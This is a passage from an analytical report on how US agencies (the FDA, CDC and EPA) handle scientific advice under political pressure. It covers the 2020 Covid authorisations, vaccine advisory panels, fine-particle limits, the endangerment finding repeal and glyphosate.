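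The FDA's use of advisory committees has been less steady. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs. The votes have continued, however, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that a committee met in July 2026 to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma. Later that month another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, short protein-like molecules, without substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called the vote a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. RAPS reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest the week before. In 2020 it was the outside experts who insisted on better evidence, but the peptide panel did not, so a committee is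 a safeguard only if its members are independent and willing to say no.

The FDA has also experimented with publishing its rejections. When it turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why, and for decades it kept these letters confidential. The public could read the statisticians' objections to aducanumab because the FDA approved it. If the agency had agreed with the statisticians and rejected the drug, the reasons would probably have stayed secret.

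Companies leave a lot out when they describe their own rejections. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14%. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters, and that September it promised to release new ones soon after sending them.

The FDA did not keep the promise for long. It paused the releases in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, confirmed the pause in July and resumed publishing days later, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency seemed to have stopped again by 12 November.

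Staff must remove trade secrets from every letter before it is published, and Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who favoured publication, said he had dropped the idea because he lacked the people to do that work. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. A law that required publication and funded the editing would solve both problems. For now, the policy depends on whoever runs the agency. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed it, has resigned, and Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect no permanent successor before Trump's term ends.

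## Emergency authorisations in 2020: rules fixed before the results

The FDA approved aducanumab using a criterion it had adopted after seeing the trial results. The year before, by contrast, it had told Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers in advance what their trials would have to show, and it kept to those rules through a presidential election. That same year, it authorised hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma for emergency use without such rules. A large trial later found that neither treatment reduced deaths among hospital patients.

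### What an emergency authorisation requires

Congress created emergency use authorisation in 2004. It lets the FDA allow doctors to use an unapproved product once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) lists the legal tests. The disease must be serious, it must be "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective", the known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" from controlled trials, but for emergency authorisation the FDA has to consider such trials only "if available".

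The looser standard makes sense when people would die waiting for a long trial. But it also takes away an official's best answer to a politician who wants a quick decision, which is that the law forbids approval without good trials. A promising laboratory result can be enough to meet the "may be effective" standard, so an official who wants to wait has to defend a personal judgement about benefits and risks. The law also doesn't require the FDA to consult an advisory committee before authorising a product.

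### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June

On 19 March 2020 Trump told reporters that hydroxychloroquine, an old drug for malaria and lupus, could be a "game changer" against Covid. Much of the excitement came from a French study of 36 patients, 20 of whom took the drug. The researchers had not assigned the treatment at random. They also left out six treated patients who did not finish the course, including three who went into intensive care and one who died.

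On 28 March, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a trial. Rick Bright ran the federal agency that had requested the authorisation. He later said in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pushed for much wider access and that the hospital limit was a compromise. In April the FDA warned that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

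On 5 June, investigators for RECOVERY, a large British trial that did assign treatment at random, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not helped. In the published results, 27% of the 1,561 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The FDA revoked the authorisation quickly, on 15 June, but the correction depended heavily on a trial in another country.

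### Convalescent plasma: 35 lives in 100, or five

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. By the summer, a programme led by the Mayo Clinic had given it to more than 35,000 Covid patients. The programme had no untreated group, so the researchers compared patients who happened to receive plasma rich in antibodies with patients who received plasma with few. Within seven days, 8.9% of the first group and 13.7% of the second had died.

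Absolute reduction: 13.7% − 8.9% = 4.8 percentage points

Relative reduction: 4.8 ÷ 13.7 = 35%

The FDA authorised plasma on Sunday 23 August, the day before the Republican convention opened. At a White House press conference, the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that out of 100 people sick with Covid, 35 "would have been saved" by plasma. The right number was about five, and 35 was impossible because only about 14 in 100 of the group that fared worse had died. Hahn wrote the next day that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that the data showed "a relative risk reduction not an absolute risk reduction".

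Even the figure of five was doubtful, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. The RECOVERY trial later randomly assigned 11,558 patients to receive plasma or not, and 24% of each group died.

The authorisation was easier to defend than the announcement. Plasma was fairly safe and might have worked, which is all the law requires. But senior scientists at the National Institutes of Health had urged the FDA to wait for better data, and the day before the announcement Trump had accused the "deep state" at the agency of delaying treatments and vaccines until after the election. An error that made the treatment look seven times as good as the data suggested therefore looked suspicious, even if it was an innocent mistake.

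### A bar for vaccines

The FDA had already set its first rule for vaccines on 30 June, before any large American trial had begun. *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (Mezher, 2020) reports that a vaccine had to be at least 50% effective in a placebo-controlled trial, with a lower bound above 30%. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* noted that naming such a figure appeared to set a precedent.

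Efficacy is the share of cases that a vaccine prevents. If 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 50 in a vaccinated group of the same size, the estimate is 50%, and the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 64%. A vaccine that just reached 50% would therefore need about 150 cases to pass. With ten cases in the placebo group and five in the vaccinated group, the estimate would still be 50%, but the trial could not rule out that the vaccine made people more likely to fall ill. The lower-bound requirement kept a company from passing by luck in a small trial.

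The FDA could not derive the 50% bar from science. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had said days earlier that he would "settle" for 75%, according to Inside Health Policy, and Heidt, in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*, found vaccine experts divided over whether the bar was too low or too demanding. The FDA made this value judgement before anyone knew which companies it would help. It also published the bar, so anyone could see if the agency moved it later. Outsiders cannot check the NSA's threshold for AI models in this way because it is secret.

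### The two-month rule

In September, newspapers reported that the FDA planned a second rule, which would require a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. At least half the participants would therefore have been followed for two months, leaving time to detect side effects that appear weeks after an injection. Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, two senior vaccine officials at the FDA, argued that confidence in a vaccine would depend on "the rigor of the clinical criteria, including the duration of follow-up" (Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*).

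Trump had often said that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and this rule made that very unlikely. Pfizer, the front-runner, began its main trial in late July and gave the two doses three weeks apart. The first volunteers would be two months past their second dose in mid-October, but the rule required the median volunteer to reach that point, and TribLive reported that Pfizer was still enrolling people in September.

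Trump said on 23 September that the plan sounded like "a political move". The administration held the guidance back for weeks, and the dispute centred on the two-month rule, according to BioCentury (2020). But two officials told New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) that nobody had blocked the guidance and it had simply gone through review.

The FDA found another way to publish its advice. It had to give an advisory committee a briefing paper for a meeting planned for 22 October. In an appendix to that paper, FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), it summarised the advice it had already given companies privately. Once the paper went online on 6 October, holding back the guidance would have achieved little except bad publicity. The agency issued the guidance hours later, as RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White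 House* (2020) describes, and Trump called the new rules a "political hit job".

The guidance set a much higher standard than the legal one, "may be effective", on the grounds that millions of healthy people would take the vaccine. The FDA wanted at least one well-designed late-stage trial showing safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) adds that the agency wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe cases of Covid.

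### The companies and the committee

The companies made the rules harder to evade. On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine developers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, had pledged to apply for authorisation only after a late-stage trial had met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA and shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They gave up little by doing so, since a rushed vaccine that went wrong could have ruined them. But if the White House had wanted an early authorisation, it would have needed a company willing to break its pledge publicly.

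The open meetings gave outsiders a chance to object to the rules before they knew the results. On 22 October the committee broadly agreed that the new criteria should be the minimum, and some members thought two months was too short, according to slides from the FDA (2020). On 10 December the committee backed Pfizer's vaccine by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention. A week later it backed Moderna's by 20 to 0, again with one abstention.

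The Washington Post reported that on 11 December Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, told Hahn to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed the account, and the FDA authorised the vaccine that evening. The data were already public and the committee had voted, so a threat could have changed the timing of the authorisation by a day or so at most.

### What the polls show

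Pollsters asked Americans throughout the year whether they would take a vaccine. Their answers measure willingness, which depends on trust but also on how much people fear the disease.

| Time of poll in 2020 | Pew: definitely or probably would | Gallup: would agree |
|---|---|---|
| May | 72% | – |
| Late July | – | 66% |
| September | 51% | 50% |
| 19 October to 1 November | – | 58% |
| Late November | 60% | 63% |

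In September, KFF, a health research organisation, found that 62% of Americans worried that political pressure would lead the FDA to rush a vaccine. The poll came shortly after the plasma announcement and during the argument over the two-month rule.

Gallup's October poll is the most useful one here because Gallup took it after the FDA published its criteria but before any company had announced results. Willingness to be vaccinated had already risen by eight points. Among Democrats, who had the most reason to suspect that a vaccine was being rushed out to help Trump, it rose from 53% to 69%. The criteria may have helped, but so may the fact that election day was close and no vaccine had appeared. By late November the results were known and Trump had lost, so the later figures can't separate these two effects.

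### Did the rules protect the decision, or did the results?

The vaccine decision would have been easy under almost any rules, because the results were far above the 50% bar. Pfizer counted eight cases among vaccinated people and 162 among those on placebo, an efficacy of 95% with an interval from about 90% to 98%. Moderna counted 11 and 185, an efficacy of 94%. Hydroxychloroquine and plasma had no comparable evidence of benefit, so the contrast between the three decisions may reflect the quality of the products more than that of the rules.

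This explanation works well for the efficacy bar, though the bar probably also helped produce the evidence. Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases and Moderna for 151, close to the roughly 150 that a barely adequate vaccine would have needed.

It works less well for the two-month rule. Pfizer had originally planned to first look at its data after 32 cases. It dropped that plan after talking to the FDA, and STAT reported that Pfizer left samples untested from late October while it changed the protocol. When it looked in November, it had 94 cases. At 32 cases, the vaccine would have passed if no more than six were in the vaccinated group, and a vaccine with 95% efficacy would be expected to have one or two. So Pfizer could quite possibly have had a striking result before the election. With such a result, the president would have pressed harder for an immediate authorisation, and the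 FDA would have had to refuse without a published rule to point to.

So the rule probably did protect the decision, mainly by settling when the FDA would make it. But Pfizer announced its results on 9 November and did not apply until 20 November, when it had the safety data, and about 1,000 Americans a day were already dying of Covid. The delay caused fewer deaths than that figure suggests, because few doses were ready and protection takes weeks to build up, but it must have caused some among people who would have had early doses.

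Nobody can know whether the FDA would have kept to its 50% minimum if the first vaccine had been 45% effective. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because the agency relaxed the requirement once a product fell short of it. According to a headline in Pink Sheet, the FDA later removed the fixed minimum and asked companies to justify their estimates instead. In June 2022 it authorised Moderna's vaccine for children aged two to five, although efficacy in that age group was only about 37%. It made the change openly and had decent reasons, since a new variant was evading every vaccine and the children's antibody levels matched those of young adults.

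### From 2021 to 2026

The next serious pressure came from a Democratic president, Joe Biden. In August 2021, before the FDA had finished its review, he announced that booster doses for most adults would begin the following month. Within two weeks, Krause and Gruber said they were leaving. On 17 September the committee voted 16–2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously supported them for older people and those at high risk. The FDA followed that advice but extended boosters to all adults in November.

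The changes went much further under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in February 2025. Peter Marks, who had led the FDA's vaccine centre in 2020, left that March after officials told him to resign or be fired. In May the new commissioner, Marty Makary, and Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, published their own advance criteria for Covid vaccines. The FDA would generally approve them for people over 65 or at high risk, and would want new placebo-controlled trials for healthy younger people. The policy was not absurd, since several European countries already limited boosters in a similar way, but the two officials did not put it to the advisory committee first. Setting rules in advance stops officials from changing them to fit a result, but doesn't ensure that the rules are good.

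Kennedy went further with the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive each vaccine. Its recommendations affect insurance coverage and determine which vaccines poorer children get free. In June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members and chose their replacements. In September the new panel recommended against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). It later weakened the advice on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines without a vote of the panel.

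A federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked most of this on 16 March 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy found some appointees "distinctly unqualified" and barred 13 of them from serving, because the law requires advisory committees to be balanced. Murphy also blocked the January cuts and set aside the new panel's votes. The administration appealed only the ruling on appointments. At a hearing in October, the appeal judges questioned whether Murphy had properly justified that ruling.

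The panel has not met since the ruling. In June the government gave it a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines, according to *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) in IDSA Reporter, a publication of one of the medical societies that brought the lawsuit. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that by September the FDA had approved a new flu vaccine that did well in older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped. Medical societies now publish their own advice. Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned from a senior CDC post in 2025, tells doctors to check information on the CDC's website against other sources.

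Some of the 2020 procedure survives at the FDA. Early in 2026 the agency refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine, then reversed that decision. Its scientists published the weaknesses they saw in the data two days before an open meeting (Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). On 18 June all nine committee members recommended the vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, the committee's first endorsement of a vaccine since 2023 (Kim (2026), in *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*). But on 30 November Kennedy named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, describes her as a vaccine sceptic who co-wrote a memo that found "no clear evidence" that Covid vaccines did children more good than harm.

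The rules of 2020 were easy to undo. The FDA wrote in its October guidance that the document bound no one, including the agency, and that "should" meant only a recommendation. The guidance worked because career scientists were willing to publish it, companies were willing to wait and a committee was free to criticise. Kennedy could replace the people involved without a vote in Congress. The CDC panel had firmer protection because medical societies could enforce a statute in court, but even that took nine months to have any effect. Murphy could bar unqualified advisers but had no power to appoint qualified replacements, and in December 2026 the health department was still collecting nominations.

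## The US Environmental Protection Agency and its outside scientists

Kennedy could discard the vaccine rules of 2020 because they were only guidance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits air pollution and approves pesticides such as glyphosate, has less freedom over air quality. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required it to consult a committee of outside scientists and explain any departure from their advice. Administrations of both parties have dismissed the committee's scientists. In June 2026 a court refused to let the EPA drop a limit on air pollution without following the required procedure.

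### How the EPA sets an air quality limit

The EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants. One is fine particles, which are bits of soot, smoke and dust less than 2.5 micrometres across. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) lists heart attacks, irregular heartbeat and aggravated asthma among the problems linked to particles.

At least every five years, EPA staff review the research on each pollutant and write a policy assessment of which limits the evidence could support. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven outsiders appointed by the EPA's administrator, discusses the drafts in open meetings and recommends a limit. The administrator, a political appointee, then proposes a limit, takes public comments and decides. If the decision "differs in any important respect" from what the committee recommended, the administrator must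 publish the reasons. Opponents can challenge those reasons in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which defers heavily to the EPA on science but checks that its explanation makes sense.

The arrangement resembles the separation of risk assessment from risk management that the National Research Council recommended in 1983. One large difference is that, under the Act, the scientists recommend a limit, which is partly a value judgement. A limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the evidence cannot settle how much margin is adequate.

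The Supreme Court made this judgement odder in 2001, when it ruled that the EPA may not consider costs in setting these limits. Leaving out costs sets C to zero in the threshold formula, C / (C + L), so the threshold is also zero and any chance of harm would justify a stricter limit. Scientists have found no level of fine particles below which the harm stops, so the formula would lead to a limit of zero, which nobody believes Congress intended. The administrator therefore has to decide how much risk is tolerable without saying what it would cost to reduce it.

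| Decision | Annual limit for fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre | What the committee had advised |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Kept at 15 | 13 to 14 |
| 2013 | Cut to 12 | 11 to 13 |
| 2020 | Kept at 12 | No agreement |
| 2024 | Cut to 9 | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 |

The D.C. Circuit enforced the duty to explain in 2009, when it sent the 2006 decision back to the EPA because the agency had not adequately explained why a limit of 15 was low enough. The judges did not choose another number, and they left that limit in force while the EPA reconsidered. The agency did not adopt a figure within the committee's range until 2013.

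### The panel that met without the agency

The committee's seven members cannot cover every specialty that bears on air pollution, so the EPA had long appointed a larger panel of specialists to help them with each pollutant, though no law required it. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then the acting administrator, dismissed the panel on particles. The EPA wanted to finish its review by the end of 2020 and said the seven members could do the work.

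The committee disagreed, and in April 2019 it asked Wheeler to bring the panel back or appoint one with similar expertise. None of the committee's own members was an epidemiologist, although the dispute was mainly about epidemiological studies. Wheeler instead appointed about a dozen consultants, who answered members' questions in writing but, unlike a panel, did not take part in the deliberations.

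A year after the dismissal, 20 former panel members met near Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, hosted the meeting. Christopher Frey, an engineer who had once chaired the official committee, ran it like an official review. The members worked from the EPA's published drafts, heard public comments, deliberated in public and wrote to the administrator. They advised an annual limit between 8 and 10, and in June 2020 they made their case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

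They could do this because the studies and the staff's drafts were already public. Government AI evaluators who lost their jobs could not do the same, because they would no longer have access to the unreleased models or the confidential results.

### From 12 to 9

Epidemiologists study whether people who breathe more particles die sooner, after allowing for differences such as age, income and smoking. Each study has a mean, the average concentration of particles in the air its subjects breathed. Most of the data lie near the mean, so the evidence of harm is usually strongest there. The EPA has no safe dose to work from, so it uses these means as a guide.

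The official committee could not agree in 2019. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the members who wanted to keep the limit at 12 saw "substantial uncertainty" in the link between particles and death or serious illness. The others pointed to studies that found harm in places below 12 and studies where the link remained after researchers excluded everyone exposed to more than 12. Wheeler sided with the first group. He averaged the means of the main American studies, got 13.5, and noted that the existing limit was lower.

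His successor under Joe Biden, Michael Regan, reopened the question in 2021 without waiting for the next five-year review. The staff added newer studies to the assessment, and a new committee unanimously advised a limit below 12. In 2024 Regan set the limit a little below 9.3, the lowest mean in the key American studies.

The choice of method could determine whether a new study changed the limit. In a made-up example, 20 studies have means that average 13.5, and a new study has a mean of 9.3. The average becomes (20 × 13.5 + 9.3) / 21 = 13.3, which is still well above 12, so the limit would not change under Wheeler's method. Under Regan's method, the same study would lower the limit to about 9.

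Wheeler's method has the worse flaw because an average of study means depends on where researchers happened to work. More studies of dirty cities would raise the average without making clean air any safer. But Regan's method puts a lot of weight on one study, and each new study in a cleaner place could lower the limit again.

Industry groups argued that the EPA's own analysis supported a limit of 10. The agency had written that a limit up to 15–18% above a study's mean would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For a mean of 9.3, that allows a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. Regan replied that he also wanted to protect people in the most polluted places, and the judges accepted this as a reason. They also wrote that 9 was not "the only permissible judgment" on the evidence, which fairly describes the choice between 9 and 10.

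The EPA did estimate the costs, in a separate analysis that Regan could not use. It projected costs of about $590 million in 2032 and up to 4,500 fewer early deaths that year. At 4,500, each death avoided would cost about $130,000. If the estimates are anywhere near right, a cost test would also have supported the cut.

The states that oppose the limit expect a "crushing expense". Their better argument, in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, is that the health evidence becomes less certain as limits fall, while each further cut costs more. That is a good argument for letting the EPA weigh costs, but only Congress can change the Act to allow it.

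### The limit in late 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office, the EPA first said it would write a rule to replace Regan's. In November 2025 it instead asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down Regan's rule. The agency "now confesses error", according to a passage quoted by the lawyer Walter Wright. The EPA argued that the Act requires a "thorough review" of the science before any change, and that Regan's staff had only supplemented an older review.

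A win in court would have spared the EPA from making a new rule, which would have required a proposal, public comments and an explanation of why the committee's unanimous view was wrong. On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously refused the EPA's request. Douglas Ginsburg, a Reagan appointee, wrote the opinion. He pointed out that the Act uses the word "thorough" for the five-yearly review but not in the next sentence, which allows earlier changes. Requiring a full review before every early change would also stop the agency from responding promptly to new science.

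The limit was still 9 in mid-November 2026, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026). Industry groups challenged it in a petition to the Supreme Court on 28 August (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*), and 25 states filed their own petition. In October, several free-market groups urged the justices to take the case, according to *CFACT joins allies in urging Supreme Court to hear challenge* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science.

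The new limit has so far had little practical effect on the dirtiest places. States have to write clean-up plans only after the EPA names the areas that exceed the limit, and the agency missed its February 2026 deadline for naming them. Earthjustice's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* reports that a California judge has ordered the agency to do so by 6 February 2027. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, calls the order a victory, but the opposing states give the same date.

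### Five authors and a climate report

The EPA made its finding on greenhouse gases without a standing committee. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that these gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and told the EPA to decide whether they endanger people. The agency found in 2009 that they do. Under the Act, that scientific judgement obliged it to limit emissions from new vehicles. PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections* describes the finding as the legal basis for nearly all federal climate rules under the Act.

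On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, citing a draft report by the Energy Department's Climate Working Group. The department published the report, which ran to about 150 pages, the same day. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen the five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all of whom had publicly criticised mainstream climate assessments. They wrote the draft in about two months, without public meetings.

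The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also argued that American policy would have an "undetectably small" direct effect on the global climate. Some of their points were sound. Mainstream assessments have also said that extra carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, and that records of some kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no clear trend.

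The main problem was how the five selected their evidence. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather complained that they had used a figure from the supplement to his 2019 paper to suggest that models exaggerate warming, and had left out the paper's main result, that past models predicted warming well. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal over 400 pages long. The five had said openly that they concentrated on topics that other assessments play down or omit. That is reasonable in a dissenting essay, but it is a poor way to establish the scientific basis for a national rule.

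The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government but are independent of it, carried out and paid for their own assessment. They published it on 17 September 2025, in time for the EPA's comment period. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, "has stood the test of time", and now has stronger evidence behind it. They described the evidence of harm to health and welfare as "beyond scientific dispute", but recommended no policy. They had only about six weeks, but much of the work was bringing together research that other scientists had already reviewed.

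### The court ruling and the final repeal

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups of outsiders that advise the government to have balanced membership, open meetings and public records. In August 2025 two campaigning groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the Energy Department under this law. Wright dissolved the working group within weeks, and the department argued that nothing was left to decide. Judge William Young disagreed, and at the end of January 2026 he ruled that the department had broken the law in how it set up and ran the group.

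The EPA announced the final repeal on 12 February 2026, less than two weeks later. Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026) reports the agency's claim that the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion. The EPA no longer relied on the working group's report and argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) cites two recent Supreme Court decisions. One requires clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic importance, and the other requires judges to interpret laws without deferring to agencies.

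The EPA added that limits on American vehicles would be "futile" because they would hardly affect the climate. The working group had attributed 3% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide to American cars and light trucks. A single source of that size has little effect, but 33 of them make up 99% of emissions, and the same argument could be made against limiting each one. The Supreme Court answered a similar government argument in 2007 by saying that agencies rarely solve a massive problem with a single rule.

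This change of justification resembles the FDA's switch to accelerated approval for aducanumab. The public had commented on one justification and the agency adopted another. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a motion in which the challengers object that the futility analysis used "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton, a blogger hostile to the challengers, calls their complaint "beyond trivial" and suspects them of stalling. They did want a delay, but that doesn't answer the objection, because nobody can criticise a calculation before seeing it.

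Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and Massachusetts and 24 other states and territories followed in March. In June, environmental and health groups brought another suit over the repeal procedure (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On 5 October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal. It also refused to pause the case while the EPA considered requests to reconsider the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). The database lists no ruling on whether the repeal is lawful.

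The EPA completed its response to public comments after it announced the repeal, so the challengers want the judges to see the version that existed at the time of the announcement. It is still unclear when the agency finished its explanation.

If the EPA wins on its reading of the Act, stronger evidence of harm will not be enough to restore the finding, even if the National Academies are right about every scientific point. A later administration would need Congress to pass a new law or the Supreme Court to change its mind.

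### What the critics of the old committees get right

Scott Pruitt, Wheeler's predecessor, thought the EPA's committees depended too much on the agency's money. In October 2017 he barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in three years. His concern was reasonable, since scientists may hesitate to contradict an agency that funds their research. But Pruitt still let scientists with industry funding serve, even though a company that sells coal or diesel has a stake in the findings and an EPA grant pays for a study whatever it finds. Two courts ruled against the ban in 2020. One of them, the D.C. Circuit, held that the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning ethics rules that already dealt with grants.

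The committee advising on particles split in 2019, and the one in 2022 was unanimous. The choice of members may explain much of that change, but not all of it. Two people sat on both committees, and one of them, who had wanted to keep the limit at 12, changed position after the newer studies came out.

The way members are chosen is a bigger weakness than their grants. Regan dismissed the whole committee in 2021, and Trump's EPA did the same in January 2025. A unanimous vote by seven members is weaker evidence if one administrator picked them all than if several administrators picked them over the years. Two of the advisers Regan dismissed sued because the new committee had no member from industry, but a judge declined to block the committee.

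A solid example of officials leaving out dissent dates from 2009. Alan Carlin, an economist at the EPA, wrote a long critique of the draft endangerment finding. His manager refused to pass it on and told him that "your comments do not help the legal or policy case for this decision." In 2011 the EPA's inspector general also criticised the outside review of the document supporting the finding, because the agency had not published the reviewers' results and one of the 12 reviewers worked for the EPA. Neither failing made the finding wrong, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012. But both gave people who distrusted the finding a legitimate grievance that the agency could easily have avoided.

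The air quality committee has a better record. In 2019 and 2022 it reported both sides of its disagreement, and the EPA summarised them in its published decisions. Wright presented the climate report as a way to open up debate, but he chose five people who largely agreed with one another, repeating the fault he was complaining about.

Critics are also right that the scientists make policy choices, because a recommended limit includes a view on how much risk is tolerable. The D.C. Circuit says that setting the number requires "policy judgment". The Act gives the final choice to an administrator who answers to an elected president. The committee could have made that choice clearer by writing that a limit of 11 would address the best-established harms for most people, and that protecting those in the most polluted places would take about 9. Regan would then have had to say whom he wanted to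 protect, and readers could have separated his values from the committee's science.

### Explaining, balancing and publishing

The duty to explain worked best when the committee agreed. It let judges reject the 2006 decision, and it made the unanimous advice Regan received hard to discard. It did very little in 2020, when a split committee gave Wheeler no recommendation to depart from and he could adopt one side's reasons as his own. An administrator who wants more freedom to decide can therefore appoint members who are likely to disagree with each other.

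The greenhouse gas repeal also exposed a gap in this duty. The same part of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to address relevant findings of the National Academy of Sciences and to explain any important difference from its recommendations. The Academies gave conclusions about the science but made no recommendations. Because the EPA relied on the meaning of the Act, it could repeal its greenhouse gas finding without showing that those conclusions were wrong.

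The law on committee membership made the working group a liability for the EPA. The lawsuit probably hastened the group's end, and the ruling gave the agency another reason not to base the repeal on the group's report, although the scientific criticism may have been reason enough. The law did not prevent the repeal of the 2009 finding. It has also done little to protect the air quality committee, because an administrator can dismiss all seven members and choose seven more, as long as the agency can defend the new group as balanced.

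Publishing required no permission from either administration. Frey's panel could not make Wheeler change the limit, and the duty to explain did not apply to its letter because the panel was no longer an official body. Its range of 8 to 10 later became the official majority's range, but the two groups were not independent. Lianne Sheppard, who chaired the new committee, had sat on Frey's panel, and Frey himself had joined the EPA's leadership in 2021. The panel did put a detailed alternative on record more than a year before Wheeler's final decision. The five climate authors could also lawfully have published their entire report as private citizens, but they would have had to persuade readers without the Energy Department's name on the cover.

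## Glyphosate: two official answers to two different questions

The EPA also licenses weedkillers, and it has disagreed for more than a decade with the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), about glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller in the world. Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, which Monsanto began selling in 1974. In March 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, found it unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA has consistently agreed with EFSA under different administrations, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

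### Hazard and risk

IARC assesses hazard. Aaron Blair, who chaired its panel of 17 experts, told Alabama Public Radio (2015) that the panel asked whether a substance could cause damage "in some circumstance, at some level of exposure". The "probably" in "probably carcinogenic" therefore describes how good the evidence is, not the odds that a farmer or a shopper will fall ill. Those odds depend on how much of the substance people are exposed to and how strong its effect is (IARC, 2015). Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) wrongly gives the classification as "possibly carcinogenic", which is IARC's next category down.

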